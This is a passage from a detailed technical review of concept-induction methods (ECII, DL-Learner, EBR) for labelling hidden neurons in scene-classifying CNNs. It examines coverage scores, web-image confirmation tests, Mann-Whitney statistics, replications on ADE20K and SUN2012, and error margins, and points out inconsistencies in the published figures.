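DL-Learner was faster on four of the five standard tests. It stops as soon as it finds a perfect solution, which on small problems can take only a few good refinements, while ECII has to complete its preparation and all its rounds before it can stop. On the photographs ECII was between about 40 and 300 times as fast, but its accuracy was much lower on the two smaller sets. The comparison puts ECII at a slight disadvantage, because the table gives DL-Learner's best solution but an average over up to five of ECII's top-ranked solutions. Even so, Sarker and Hitzler concluded that they had been too optimistic about accuracy on the smaller ontologies.

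On the two largest sets, DL-Learner had found only "contains something" after 75 minutes. This expression is true of every tagged image, so its score of 0.375 is the proportion of positives, and an expression true of no image would have scored 0.625. ECII scored 0.937 on ADE20K III, far above that baseline. On ADE20K IV, the ontology was too large for the full reasoner to check ECII's answer, and ECII's own score was 0.660, barely above 0.625.

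ECII's own scores can also overstate accuracy. For the Moral Reasoner, a set of cases about guilt, DL-Learner found the one-word answer "guilty". ECII's best solutions included "plan not known, or not careful, or guilty". ECII rated these solutions as perfect, but the full reasoner measured their average accuracy at 0.785. On ADE20K I, ECII's score was 0.744, while the full reasoner measured an accuracy of 0.416.

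DL-Learner also has a faster mode that replaces the full reasoner with an approximate check. When Sarker and Hitzler gave this mode the same time as ECII, ECII still scored higher on all four photograph sets (0.846 against 0.413 on ADE20K II, for example). ECII's advantage on these sets comes from how it builds candidates as well as from avoiding the reasoner. On the Yinyang and Forte problems, the fast mode did better than ECII's default. Keeping the common classes raised ECII's score to 1.000 on both problems. It also raised the score on ADE20K I from 0.744 to 1.000, but made that run twelve times as long.

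### What "not entailed" means when a tag is missing

Kamdem Teyou and colleagues give an example of incomplete data. In their knowledge base, Bob, Paul and Ani are persons, Bob knows Paul, and Ani knows Joe, but there is no information about what Joe is. The knowledge base therefore entails that Bob knows a person, but not that Ani does. Under the open-world reading of standard description logic, it is unknown whether Ani knows a person, whereas under the closed-world reading, Ani knows no person.

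For photographs, the two readings differ only for some kinds of description. Suppose an image has the tags "sink", "stove" and "window", and nobody has recorded whether the list is complete.

| Expression | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| contains a sink | entailed | true |
| contains a floor | not entailed | false |
| contains no floor | not entailed | true |

For a negative example, concept induction requires only that the ontology not entail the expression. "Contains a floor" meets that condition for this image whether the kitchen has no floor or the annotator just did not mark it. "Contains no floor", like the negative solutions DL-Learner returned in 2017, can describe a positive example only if the program treats the list of tags as complete.

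Whenever ECII uses "not", it treats everything missing from the membership list for D as a non-D, whereas a full reasoner would require proof. This is one reason ECII's own score can exceed the checked one. ECII also treats "or" more simply than a full reasoner, which can infer that something is an A or a B without determining which. Sarker and Hitzler attribute ECII's poor result on the Moral Reasoner to statements of this kind.

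The published neuron labels contain neither "not" nor "or", so they avoid both problems, but missing tags still affect their scores. If a positive image is missing a tag, as with the overlooked truck in the street example, a label can lose a point it deserves, and if a negative image is missing one, the label can keep a point it should lose. Dalal and colleagues found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete for a later test of the labels, so they paid online workers to add missing ones to 1,050 images.

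### Reasoning over a bare class hierarchy

Dalal and colleagues describe their method as deductive reasoning over background knowledge. With the ontology they use, the deduction is very simple. The Wikipedia hierarchy contains only classes and subclass links, and the photographs add only lists of objects. No statement makes two classes exclude each other or defines one class through a relation to another. A program can therefore find everything the ontology entails about an image in two steps:

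- Take each object tag and follow the subclass links upwards, noting every class on the way.
- Collect these classes into one list for the image.

An image satisfies "contains a vehicle" exactly when "vehicle" is on its list. The reasoner can then find the best label by counting how many positive and how many negative lists include each class or pair of classes.

For labels this simple, ECII's shortcuts do not introduce reasoning errors, so its low checked accuracy on ADE20K I and II does not directly apply to the neuron studies. Its search is still incomplete, so it may miss a better label. All the names in the published labels appear to be tags or synonyms of tags, so checking them requires little reasoning, just a count of the photographs with a given tag and no subclass links.

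In the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues argue that the method is transparent because users can trace each explanation back through logical steps. Anyone with the tags and activations can check why "cross_walk" ranked first for neuron 1, which they couldn't do in the same way if a large neural network had proposed the label. But the steps only explain how the label fits the tags, not how the network being studied computed the activation.

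### Coverage and its imbalance problem

The neuron studies rank labels by coverage, which is the same as ECII's accuracy formula above. Sen Sarma and colleagues also use it for the SUN2012 photographs. Coverage weights every image equally, so if negatives greatly outnumber positives, the score depends almost entirely on the negatives.

Suppose a neuron has 20 positive images and 980 negative ones. The table compares four possible expressions on three measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives classified correctly and the share of negatives classified correctly. F1 combines the share of positives that the expression matches with the share of its matches that are positives, and is high only if both are high.

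| Expression | Positives matched | Negatives matched | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true of no image | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| true of a single positive | 1 | 0 | 0.981 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| true of most positives and few negatives | 15 | 10 | 0.985 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| true of all positives and a tenth of the negatives | 20 | 98 | 0.902 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Coverage gives a higher score to an expression that matches no images (0.980) than to one that matches every positive and excludes nine tenths of the negatives (0.902). Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with scores of 0.50 and 0.95. Coverage also barely separates the useful third expression from the two useless ones above it. F1 also gives the last expression a low score, because most of the images it matches are negatives, but it gives the empty expression zero.

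Whether this happened in the neuron studies depends on the actual sizes of P and N, which the label tables don't give. With a pool of 1,370 images, a coverage of 0.999 means the label misclassified at most two images. If P contained 50 images, the label must have matched at least 48 of them, which would be impressive. But if P contained only one or two, an expression that matched no images could have scored just as well.

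Three labels suggest that very small positive sets did occur. Dalal and colleagues tested each label on new images from a web search, and these three almost never activated their neuron:

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | New images of the label that activated it | Other new images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | spatula, nuts | 0.999 | 2.4% (3 of 126) | 0.9% |
| 58 | plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% (3 of 80) | 3.9% |
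| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0% (0 of 87) | 1.2% |

These neurons hardly responded to any of the new images, whatever they showed. They probably responded to few of the original photographs too, which would have left few positives, and unusual pairs such as paper towels and a jar are easy to find in a few photographs of kitchens. Even a perfect score is weak evidence. Neuron 28's label, "flooring, fluorescent_tube", had a coverage of 1.000, which with at most 1,370 images means no errors, but only 38 percent of the new images activated the neuron.

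The pattern also appears among the twelve of the 50 labels with coverage of 0.999 or 1.000. On average, 45 percent of the new images for these labels activated the neuron, compared with 71 percent for the twelve labels with coverage below 0.990. Small positive sets would explain this, because they make high coverage easier to reach and a coincidental label more likely. With so few labels, the difference may partly be chance, but higher coverage clearly did not mean a better label.

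Coverage cannot work as a quality filter in these conditions. In their second 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues wrote that they would have rejected labels with low coverage, but every label scored above 0.960. The expression in the illustration above that is true of no image would also have passed. Dalal and colleagues mention F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1, as a possible replacement. With it, an expression that matches no image would no longer score well. Very small positive sets would still be a problem, because a label that matches the only positive image and no negative gets a perfect score on all three measures. Publishing the size of P beside each label would let readers recognise such cases.

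### Newer concept learners and faulty data

Recent work on concept learning has looked for ways to handle contradictory and missing data. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so a single one can make a reasoner useless for the whole ontology. Contradictions are common in large knowledge bases, and standard reasoners often stop when they encounter one. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues point out that DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, lists both Virginia and British America as George Washington's birthplace.

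Their replacement, EBR, is a neural reasoner. It first trains a model that represents every individual, class and relation as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model uses these embeddings to estimate how likely a simple statement, such as "Joe is a person", is to be true. EBR accepts statements above a chosen threshold and combines the resulting sets by intersection, union and subtraction, much as ECII does with its membership lists. Because EBR estimates each statement separately, a contradiction elsewhere does not stop it, and it can accept a plausible fact nobody entered.

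On complete data without errors, EBR retrieved almost exactly the same individuals as the symbolic reasoners once the embeddings were large enough. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues then introduced inconsistencies into two of the datasets at a rate of 10 percent and ran four concept learners on them. OCEL and CELOE belong to DL-Learner. EvoLearner uses an evolutionary algorithm, and CLIP (unrelated to the image model) speeds up its search by predicting the length of the solution. Pellet produced no result in any of these tests. The table compares F1 scores for EBR and FIC, DL-Learner's fast approximate check, which also tolerates contradictions.

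| Learner | Chemical compounds, FIC | Chemical compounds, EBR | Historical data, FIC | Historical data, EBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEL | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| CELOE | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| EvoLearner | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| CLIP | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

EBR was better with every learner on the chemical data, but on the historical data it helped two learners and harmed the other two. FIC, which is older and simpler, already provided much of the tolerance for contradictions. FIC was also faster on five of the six datasets and equally fast on the smallest. On the chemical data, FIC took 5.0 seconds on average and EBR took 10.3, not counting the time to train EBR's embeddings.

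Tolerating contradictions would change little in the current neuron studies, because a hierarchy with only subclass links cannot contradict itself. It would matter with a richer ontology, such as one in which nothing can be both a road and a river. Filling gaps could help sooner, since ADE20K's annotators missed many objects. When Kamdem Teyou and colleagues removed statements at random, EBR generally matched or beat the symbolic reasoners at recovering the right individuals, although all of them got worse as more statements were removed. But if EBR filled the gaps, the explanation would depend partly on a neural network's guesses, as it does with pseudo-labels.

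## Testing the labels on new images

A label can have high coverage by coincidence, so Dalal and colleagues test each label in two stages on new images from a web search.

### Confirming a label

Dalal and colleagues enter each label in Google Images and download the first results, nominally up to 200. They keep only JPEG files of at least 224 by 224 pixels, the network's input size. A two-part label such as "road, car" has to bring up results for both words. Images found with a neuron's own label are its target images, and images found with the other neurons' labels are its non-target images. For example, a picture from the "cross_walk" search is a target image for neuron 1 and a non-target image for the neuron labelled "road".

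The group uses 80 percent of each label's images in the first stage and holds back the other 20 percent for the second. It runs the first-stage images through the network and calculates, for each neuron, the percentage of target images that activate it (the target activation rate) and the percentage of non-target images that do (the non-target activation rate). If the target rate is at least 80 percent, the group counts the label as confirmed, regardless of the non-target rate. Dalal and colleagues call the 80 percent cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

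For neuron 1, the search for "cross_walk" returned 233 images, and the first stage used 186 of them. Of these, 165 activated the neuron, a target rate of 88.7 percent, which confirmed the label. The neuron's non-target rate was 28.9 percent.

Dalal and colleagues also looked at some of the exceptions. Most of the crosswalk images they show that did not activate the neuron were computer-generated, whereas ADE20K consists of photographs. Another showed mostly sky and a sign, with no crossing visible on the ground. The non-target images that did activate the neuron came from searches such as "central_reservation" (the strip between two carriageways), "road, car" and "fire_hydrant", so other parts of the road may have triggered it. Several of these pictures also contained bushes. ECII's third-ranked label for this neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48 percent of the images found by searching for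 that label activated it. Dalal and colleagues had also noticed in 2023 that some of the neuron's original positive examples may not contain a crosswalk. Together, these findings suggest that neuron 1 responds to something broader than its label.

### The Mann-Whitney U test

The second stage uses the held-back images to check whether a neuron's activations are higher for target images than for non-target images. Dalal and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney U test, which is based on the ranks of the activations rather than their exact sizes.

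Suppose a neuron's activations are 5, 4 and 2 for three target images, and 3, 1, 0 and 0 for four non-target images. Pairing each target image with each non-target image gives 12 pairs. The target image has the higher activation in 11 of them, all except 2 against 3. This count is called U, and a tie adds one half to it. If the label had nothing to do with the neuron, U would be around 6, half the number of pairs. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a U at least this far from 6.

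For larger samples, the usual method is to convert U into a z-score:

z = (U − n₁n₂/2) / √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of target and non-target images. Software often adjusts the denominator for ties. The further z is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. A label passes if p is below 0.05. In the original study's tables, a negative z means the target images rank higher.

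The test suits these neurons because it does not require activations to follow a bell curve. Many neurons output exactly zero for a large share of images and a wide range of values for the rest. A single very high activation also has little effect on the result.

For neuron 1, the 47 held-back crosswalk images had a median activation of 4.13, compared with 0.00 for the non-target images. Forty-three of the crosswalk images (91.5 percent) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9 percent of the non-target images. The z-score was −8.92 (p < 0.00001), which implies that in a random pair of one crosswalk image and one non-target image, the crosswalk image would have the higher activation more than 80 percent of the time.

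### Results for the 50 active neurons

Of the 50 neurons that ever activated, 20 had their top label confirmed. These 20 neurons have 19 distinct labels, because neurons 22 and 54 are both labelled "skyscraper". Every confirmed label except "building" then passed the statistical test, leaving 19 neurons with 18 distinct labels. The 2026 article correctly gives 19 distinct labels at the confirmation stage, but it gives both 19 and 18 as the number of distinct labels that passed the test. The correct number is 18.

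The table shows some of the results. The medians and z-scores come from the held-back images, which the group used only for confirmed labels.

| Neuron | Label | Target rate | Non-target rate | Median activation, target / non-target | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 2.12 / 0.00 | −7.15 | passed |
| 1 | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 4.13 / 0.00 | −8.92 | passed |
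| 48 | road | 100.0% | 73.9% | 6.65 / 2.30 | −7.78 | passed |
| 43 | central_reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 8.08 / 3.60 | −5.94 | passed |
| 18 | slope | 92.1% | 69.9% | 1.44 / 1.00 | −2.03 | passed |
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 2.00 / 1.50 | −1.28 | failed the test |
| 23 | fire_escape | 61.1% | 18.3% | | | not confirmed |
| 20 | fire_hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% | | | not confirmed |

Neuron 0 responded to 89 percent of the images found with "building", but it also responded to 72 percent of all the others. In the second stage, a building image had the higher activation in only about 56 percent of pairs, and the p-value was 0.0995. The many non-target images that contain buildings, such as those found with "skyscraper" or "fire_escape", are not enough to explain this result. Images from searches for streets, towers and other outdoor structures make up about 40 percent of the non-target images.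 Even if all of these activated the neuron, about half of the rest, which came mostly from searches for household objects, must have activated it too.

"Slope" passed by a small margin, with the target image ahead in about 60 percent of pairs. With 20 tests at the 0.05 level, a label or two could pass by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. "Slope" (p = 0.0209) and "footboard, chain" (p = 0.0049) would then fail as well, leaving 17 neurons whose labels pass.

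Of the 30 neurons whose labels were not confirmed, 11 responded less often to images of their own label than to other images. One of these was the neuron labeled "fire_hydrant", although the label's coverage was 0.990. In ADE20K, a hydrant is usually a small detail in a street scene, whereas an image search probably returns close-ups. The neuron may have been responding to the rest of the street.

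The group also repeated the procedure with each neuron's second-ranked label and confirmed 14 of these labels, all of which passed the statistical test. Some belong to neurons whose first label had failed. For neuron 50, ECII's first-ranked label, "night_table", had a target rate of 66 percent, while its second, "pillow", had a rate of 99 percent. Both objects are found in bedrooms.

### What counts as an activation

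Whether a label is confirmed depends on how activation is defined. The table captions define it as at least 80 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, the same cut-off used for the positive examples. For neuron 1, that would be 8.72. According to the 2023 paper, 43 of the 47 held-back crosswalk images reached this value.

It cannot be right that 43 of 47 images reached 8.72, because the same paragraph gives a median of 4.13 and a mean of 4.17. If 43 images had reached 8.72, the median would be at least 8.72 and the mean at least 7.98.

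A second table in the 2026 article explains the discrepancy. It lists error margins, the non-target rates at several activation levels. For "building", it repeats the target rate of 89.024 percent and the non-target rate of 72.328 percent, but describes both as the share of images with an activation above zero. Only 2.276 percent of the non-target images exceeded 60 percent of the neuron's maximum, so 72 percent of them cannot have exceeded 80 percent. The figures for other labels, including "central_reservation", also reappear in the above-zero columns.

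The medians support the same reading. If "activates" means "outputs more than zero", a neuron that activates for fewer than half of its non-target images must have a non-target median of zero, and one that activates for more than half must have a median above zero. All 20 neurons in the second-stage table fit this pattern. For example, neuron 30 activated for 49.93 percent of its non-target images and has a median of 0.00, while neuron 8 activated for 54.40 percent and has a median of 0.32.

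The published percentages therefore almost certainly count any activation above zero, so confirmation is a much easier test than the one described in the captions. Under the stated rule, "cross_walk" would not have been confirmed, because more than half of its held-back images fell below 8.72. The median crosswalk image reached 38 percent of the neuron's maximum, too low to qualify as a positive example. The first stage therefore checks only whether images of a label activate the neuron at all, although the label came from images that activated it strongly.

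The looser rule also favours neurons that respond to many non-target images. The 20 neurons with confirmed labels responded to an average of 56 percent of non-target images, compared with 30 percent for the other 30 neurons. Neuron 43 responds to 85 percent of them, so it would probably have passed with many unrelated labels too.

The loose rule does not affect the Mann-Whitney results themselves, because the test uses the activations directly and has no cut-off. They remain good evidence that most of the 19 labels are related to what their neurons respond to. But the test covered only labels that had passed the first stage, so the rule still influenced which labels were tested.

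### Weaknesses in the design

The first stage does not use the non-target rate, so it can reject a more selective label and accept a less selective one. "Fire_escape" was not confirmed for neuron 23, although images of fire escapes activated it more than three times as often as other images did. "Central_reservation" was confirmed for neuron 43 with a gap of only 11 percentage points between the target and non-target rates. Half of the 20 confirmed labels have a gap of less than 30 points, and only five have a gap of more than 50.

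Counting how often a label taken from another neuron passes the 80 percent threshold would help put the threshold in context. The group could calculate this without collecting new images, because every image had gone through the whole network. The papers don't give this count, only each neuron's average over all the other labels.

The target images are also unreliable because the procedure does not check that they show the labelled concept. The search for "buffet", for example, may have returned images that do not show one. A label may therefore fail because the search returned the wrong images. Both stages use results from the same search, so any bias in the first batch is likely to recur in the held-back images. If "cross_walk" mostly returns city streets with tall buildings, the label could pass both stages because the neuron responds to the buildings.

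The non-target images make this problem worse because they are so varied, and a large share of them show bathrooms, kitchens and bedrooms. A neuron that responded to streets in general would respond more strongly to crosswalk images than to these rooms, so it would pass the test as a crosswalk detector. A stricter test would compare streets with crosswalks to similar streets without them.

Some non-target images also contain the labelled concept, which makes a good label look worse. For example, neuron 48 is labelled "road", but images found with "road, car" count as non-target images for it. When the neuron responds to one of them, the response raises the non-target rate even though it fits the label.

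### Repeating the study on other scenes

The original results came from one trained network. To make the work easier to repeat, the group automated it with software that runs in four stages. The software trains the network and records its activations, runs ECII on all 64 neurons in parallel, downloads 100 images for each of a neuron's top three labels, and runs the statistical tests.

In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (2025), Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler used this software on five sets of ADE20K scenes. They trained a new ResNet50V2 network for each set and used 80 images per label for confirmation and 20 for the statistical test. Set 1 has the same ten categories as the original study. Sets 2 and 3 have ten new categories each, with only 983 and 676 images respectively. Set 4 combines the first three sets, and set 5 adds 20 more categories.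 Sen Sarma and colleagues used SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes, in two further studies.

| Study | Scene categories | Confirmed | Passed the test | Distinct labels that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ADE20K study | 10 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Set 1 | 10 (same as original) | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| Set 2 | 10 | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| Set 3 | 10 | not in the paper | 15 | not in the paper |
| Set 4 | 30 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
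| Set 5 | 50 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| SUN2012 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 23 |
| SUN2012, retrained | 10 | 25 | 24 | not in the paper |

Akkamahadevi and colleagues conclude that they replicated the original findings. The number of successful labels is indeed similar in the first four sets, but the labels themselves changed. Only three of the 14 distinct labels that passed in set 1 had also passed in the original study: "skyscraper", "night_table" and "mountain, bushes". Neither "road" nor "cross_walk" was among the 14, although the network still had to recognise streets and highways.

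Akkamahadevi and colleagues note that neuron 22's label changed from "skyscraper" to "bus, autobus", which they attribute to randomness in training and concept induction's sensitivity to small differences in activation. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so unless two networks start from the same random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 22 in one to match neuron 22 in the other. It makes more sense to compare the full sets of labels, which overlap very little. The two networks may have learned different features, or ECII may have given similar features different labels. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

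Set 2 shows how much the labels depend on the choice of scenes. Ten of its 17 successful neurons are labelled "mountain". Snowy mountains are the set's only outdoor category, and the other nine are interiors such as offices, corridors and hotel rooms. A neuron that detected snow, open sky or daylight would respond most strongly to the mountain photographs, and the label "mountain" would separate those photographs from the interiors. The search images would also activate the neuron.

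"Tree" and "sky" were also confirmed in set 2 but failed the statistical test. "Sky" had a target rate of 100 percent on the held-back images and a non-target rate of 84 percent. Its non-target images included pictures found with "mountain", most of which presumably show the sky.

The same overlap seems to have affected the mountain neurons. The published percentages fit a pool of 1,100 non-target images for every neuron tested in this set, including the ten labelled "mountain". This suggests that the 180 pictures downloaded for the other nine mountain neurons counted as non-target images. Neuron 8 responded to 22 percent of the pool, or 244 images. If these included all 180 mountain pictures, it responded to only 64 of the other 920, or 7 percent. Its label would then be considerably better than it appears from the published figures.

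Only eight labels were confirmed in set 5, and seven of them passed the test. Akkamahadevi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the small number of images for the new categories and neurons that respond to more than one category. The layer still had 64 neurons but now had to separate 50 categories, so more neurons probably had to respond to several categories, and a short label would describe those neurons poorly. The decline was not gradual, however, since all 19 confirmed labels passed in set 4, which had 30 categories.

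### SUN2012 and the effect of retraining

For the SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues used InceptionV3, a different convolutional network, which classified 92.7 percent of the validation images correctly. Nine of the ten scene categories match those in the original study, with snowy mountains replacing conference rooms. The group confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those labels passed the statistical test. The three that failed were "cars" (neuron 28), "plant" (neuron 40) and "field" (neuron 50), though "cars" passed for neuron 61 and "field" for neuron 9.

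Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 confirmed neurons for SUN2012 with 19 for ADE20K, but those 19 had also passed the statistical test. SUN2012 still did better at each stage, with 32 neurons confirmed against 20 for ADE20K, and 29 passing the test against 19. The reason is unclear because the dataset, the network and the number of search images per label had all changed.

Six of the 32 neurons are labelled "snowy_mountain", which is one of the network's ten training categories. Four other labels also include the name of a training category: "skyscraper" (twice), "skyscraper, river_water" and "bedroom, duvet". It is unsurprising that some neurons in this layer respond mainly to one category, because the layer sits directly before the output. But such a label adds little to what researchers could learn from the weights that connect the neuron to the output scores. The test is also easier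 for these labels, because the search returns the kind of picture the network learned to recognise.

Neuron 60 has the label "brocoli [sic], cheese". Its target rate was 94 percent and its non-target rate 39 percent, and it passed the statistical test with a z-score of −5.89. A detector for broccoli and cheese has no obvious use in a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and streets. The neuron may respond to something that often appears with food, such as a kitchen counter or a laid table, or to some visual feature of close-up food photographs. The test shows only that pictures found by searching for the label activate the neuron more than pictures from other searches do, and the 39 percent rate means that many of those other pictures activate it too.

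Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, later repeated the whole SUN2012 procedure with a retrained network to prepare for comparing photographs with AI-generated images. They confirmed 25 labels, and 24 of those passed the test. The one that failed was "skyscraper" for neuron 41, which responded to 80 percent of the held-back target images and 70 percent of the non-target images. They describe the differences from the earlier run as slight and attribute them to retraining. But the number of confirmed labels fell by more than a fifth with the same dataset and type of network, so small differences in these totals between studies mean little.

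All these studies come from the same group and use the same kind of 64-neuron layer, the same ontology and the same cut-offs. The ADE20K sets also overlap, since set 4 contains the first three and set 5 contains set 4. As in the original study, the medians published in the replications fit a rule that counts any value above zero as an activation, provided we correct for the mean and median columns that Akkamahadevi and colleagues appear to have swapped. In set 1, for example, they list a mean of 0.00 and a median of 0.49 for neuron 13's non-target activations. The neuron responded to only 33 percent of those images and activations cannot be negative here, so the median must be zero and the mean must be above zero. The replications therefore share the original study's lenient confirmation rule, and their agreement with that study does not show that the rule is sound.

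## False alarms and error margins

Neuron 43, with the confirmed label "central_reservation", activates for 95.5 percent of its target images but also for 85.0 percent of other images. Its activation is therefore very weak evidence that a photograph shows a central reservation.

### Why a label needs two rates

The target activation rate (TLA) measures how often a neuron activates when the labeled concept is present, but anyone using the label needs to know how often the concept is present when the neuron activates. A neuron that activated for every image would have a target rate of 100 percent for any label in the dictionary, yet its activation would provide no information about what an image contains.

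Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, use two terms from information retrieval to describe the problem. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of found documents that are relevant. The target rate is a form of recall. To cover precision, they use the non-target activation rate (Non-TLA). They treat a high non-target rate and low precision as much the same thing, but the non-target rate is a share of the images without the concept, while precision is a share of the images that activate the neuron.

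A high target rate is not enough to choose between two labels for the same neuron. "Mountain", which ECII also proposed for neuron 43, has a target rate of 99.4 percent, higher than that of "central_reservation", but its non-target rate is 88.5 percent. Both labels look successful because the neuron responds to most things.

The SUN2012 replication has the same problem. Sen Sarma and colleagues list 32 labels with target rates of at least 80 percent, but their non-target rates run from 23 to 78 percent. For 18 of the 32, more than half of the non-target images activate the neuron. "Fence" passes the confirmation rule more easily than "crosswalk", with a target rate of 98.8 percent compared with 81.3 percent. But the fence neuron also responds to 77.9 percent of non-target images and the crosswalk neuron to only 23.4 percent, so "crosswalk" is much more informative as a label.

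Sen Sarma and colleagues define the non-target rate differently, as the share of target images that activate some other neuron. Their figures fit the original definition better. Six neurons labelled "snowy_mountain" share the same target images, so their rates should be nearly equal under the new definition, but they range from 41 to 68 percent.

### Error margins at four activation levels

A neuron that responds weakly to many things may respond strongly to only a few. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler therefore calculated non-target rates for activations above zero and above 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's maximum. They did this for each neuron's three top-ranked labels and kept those with a target rate above 80 percent. They call the resulting non-target rate the label's error margin. The table shows some of the results in percent.

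| Label | Neuron | Target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation | 43 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| road | 48 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 47.9 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| building | 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| buffet | 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| cross_walk | 1 | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| open_fireplace, coffee_table | 41 | 88.5 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

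The margins shrink quickly as the threshold rises, but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a stricter threshold lowers the non-target rate of any label, right or wrong. It also lowers the target rate. The published tables give the target rate only for activations above zero, so readers cannot see how many correct detections each higher threshold removes.

The published median activation for held-back crosswalk images was only 38 percent of neuron 1's maximum. At the 40 percent threshold, the neuron therefore misses more than half of these images, though it raises very few false alarms.

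Neuron 43 does better. Its median activation for non-target images was 3.60, which is between 20 and 40 percent of the maximum according to the table. The maximum is therefore at most 18, and the 40 percent threshold is at most 7.2. The median activation for images of a central reservation was 8.08, so more than half of these images exceeded the threshold, compared with 19.7 percent of the others. A strong activation of neuron 43 is thus some evidence for its label, although a weak one provides almost no evidence.

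### Combining neurons

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler did not expect single neurons to be precise, because a network can spread information about one concept over several neurons. They therefore also counted how often all the neurons in a group activate for the same image. Since 64 neurons can form 2⁶⁴ groups, far too many to test, they combined only neurons for which ECII had proposed the same or a related label. For "skyscraper" they found four such neurons and tested various combinations of them.

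| Neurons that must all activate | Target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.87% |

Requiring another neuron to activate can only lower both rates, but it helps because the non-target rate falls much faster. Between the first row and the last, the non-target rate falls by about three quarters and the target rate by about a fifth. The target rate of 80.6 percent applies to activations above zero. The tables do not give the target rate at the 20 percent threshold, where the non-target rate is 0.87 percent, but it cannot be higher than 80.6 percent.

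Whether the fourth neuron, neuron 26, is worth adding depends on the use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a skyscraper. The first three neurons would detect about 95 of them and raise 262 false alarms. All four would detect 81 and raise 118 false alarms.

Neurons 22, 54 and 63 also tend to activate for the same non-target images. All three activate for 29 percent of these images, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected if they responded independently. Perhaps all three respond to something that skyscrapers share with other pictures, such as open sky or tall straight edges, in which case adding more neurons of the same kind would not remove the error.

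For "pillow", neurons 3 and 50 together have a target rate of 97.6 percent, almost as high as either one alone. Their joint non-target rate is 46.5 percent, compared with 61.3 and 66.8 percent separately. "Building" and "road" improve in a similar way. But combining neurons requires several with related labels, and only five labels in the analysis have them, including the synonyms "road" and "route". "Cross_walk" and "central_reservation" each have only one neuron.

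For neuron 22 alone, raising the threshold from zero to 20 percent cuts the non-target rate from 54.9 to 21.9 percent. The target rate at that threshold is missing, so readers can't tell whether a group of neurons does better than a single neuron with a stricter threshold.

### Checking the margins on annotated photographs

The margins came from web searches, so the group tested them on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images to which online workers had added missing annotations. The group recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each one $5 for a task of about 40 minutes. It divided the images into 35 batches of 30 and assigned five workers to each batch. For every image, the workers ticked whichever of 33 concepts applied.

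The checklist consisted of the labels, so participants had to choose between "road" and "route" and decide whether a bathroom showed "tap and crapper", "potty and flusher" or both. The papers do not explain how the group combined the five participants' answers. For "building and dome", the published percentages fit a total of 577 non-target images. That leaves up to 473 images that may have counted as showing a building with a dome, which is implausibly high for a random selection of scenes. Some participants may have ticked the option whenever they saw a building.

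The group expected the non-target rates on ADE20K to be no higher than on the Google images. It ran a one-sided Mann-Whitney test for each of the 33 concepts at each of four thresholds, 132 comparisons in all, and counted a concept as confirmed if p was below 0.05. It then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values, to the confirmed concepts at each threshold. The last two columns below come from comparing the published rates directly.

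| Threshold | Confirmed concepts (of 33) | Wilcoxon p-value | Confirmed, but higher on ADE20K | All concepts higher on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 13 | 0.0001 | 0 | 5 |
| above 20% | 15 | 0.0004 | 2 | 5 |
| above 40% | 21 | 0.048 | 8 | 15 |
| above 60% | 23 | 0.058 | 11 | 18 |

In the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues conclude that the margins hold or improve on ADE20K. For activations above zero, that is true of 28 of the 33 concepts. The figure for "road", for example, drops from 44.6 to 8.5 percent. But at the 60 percent threshold, more than half of the concepts have a higher rate on ADE20K than the margin allows.

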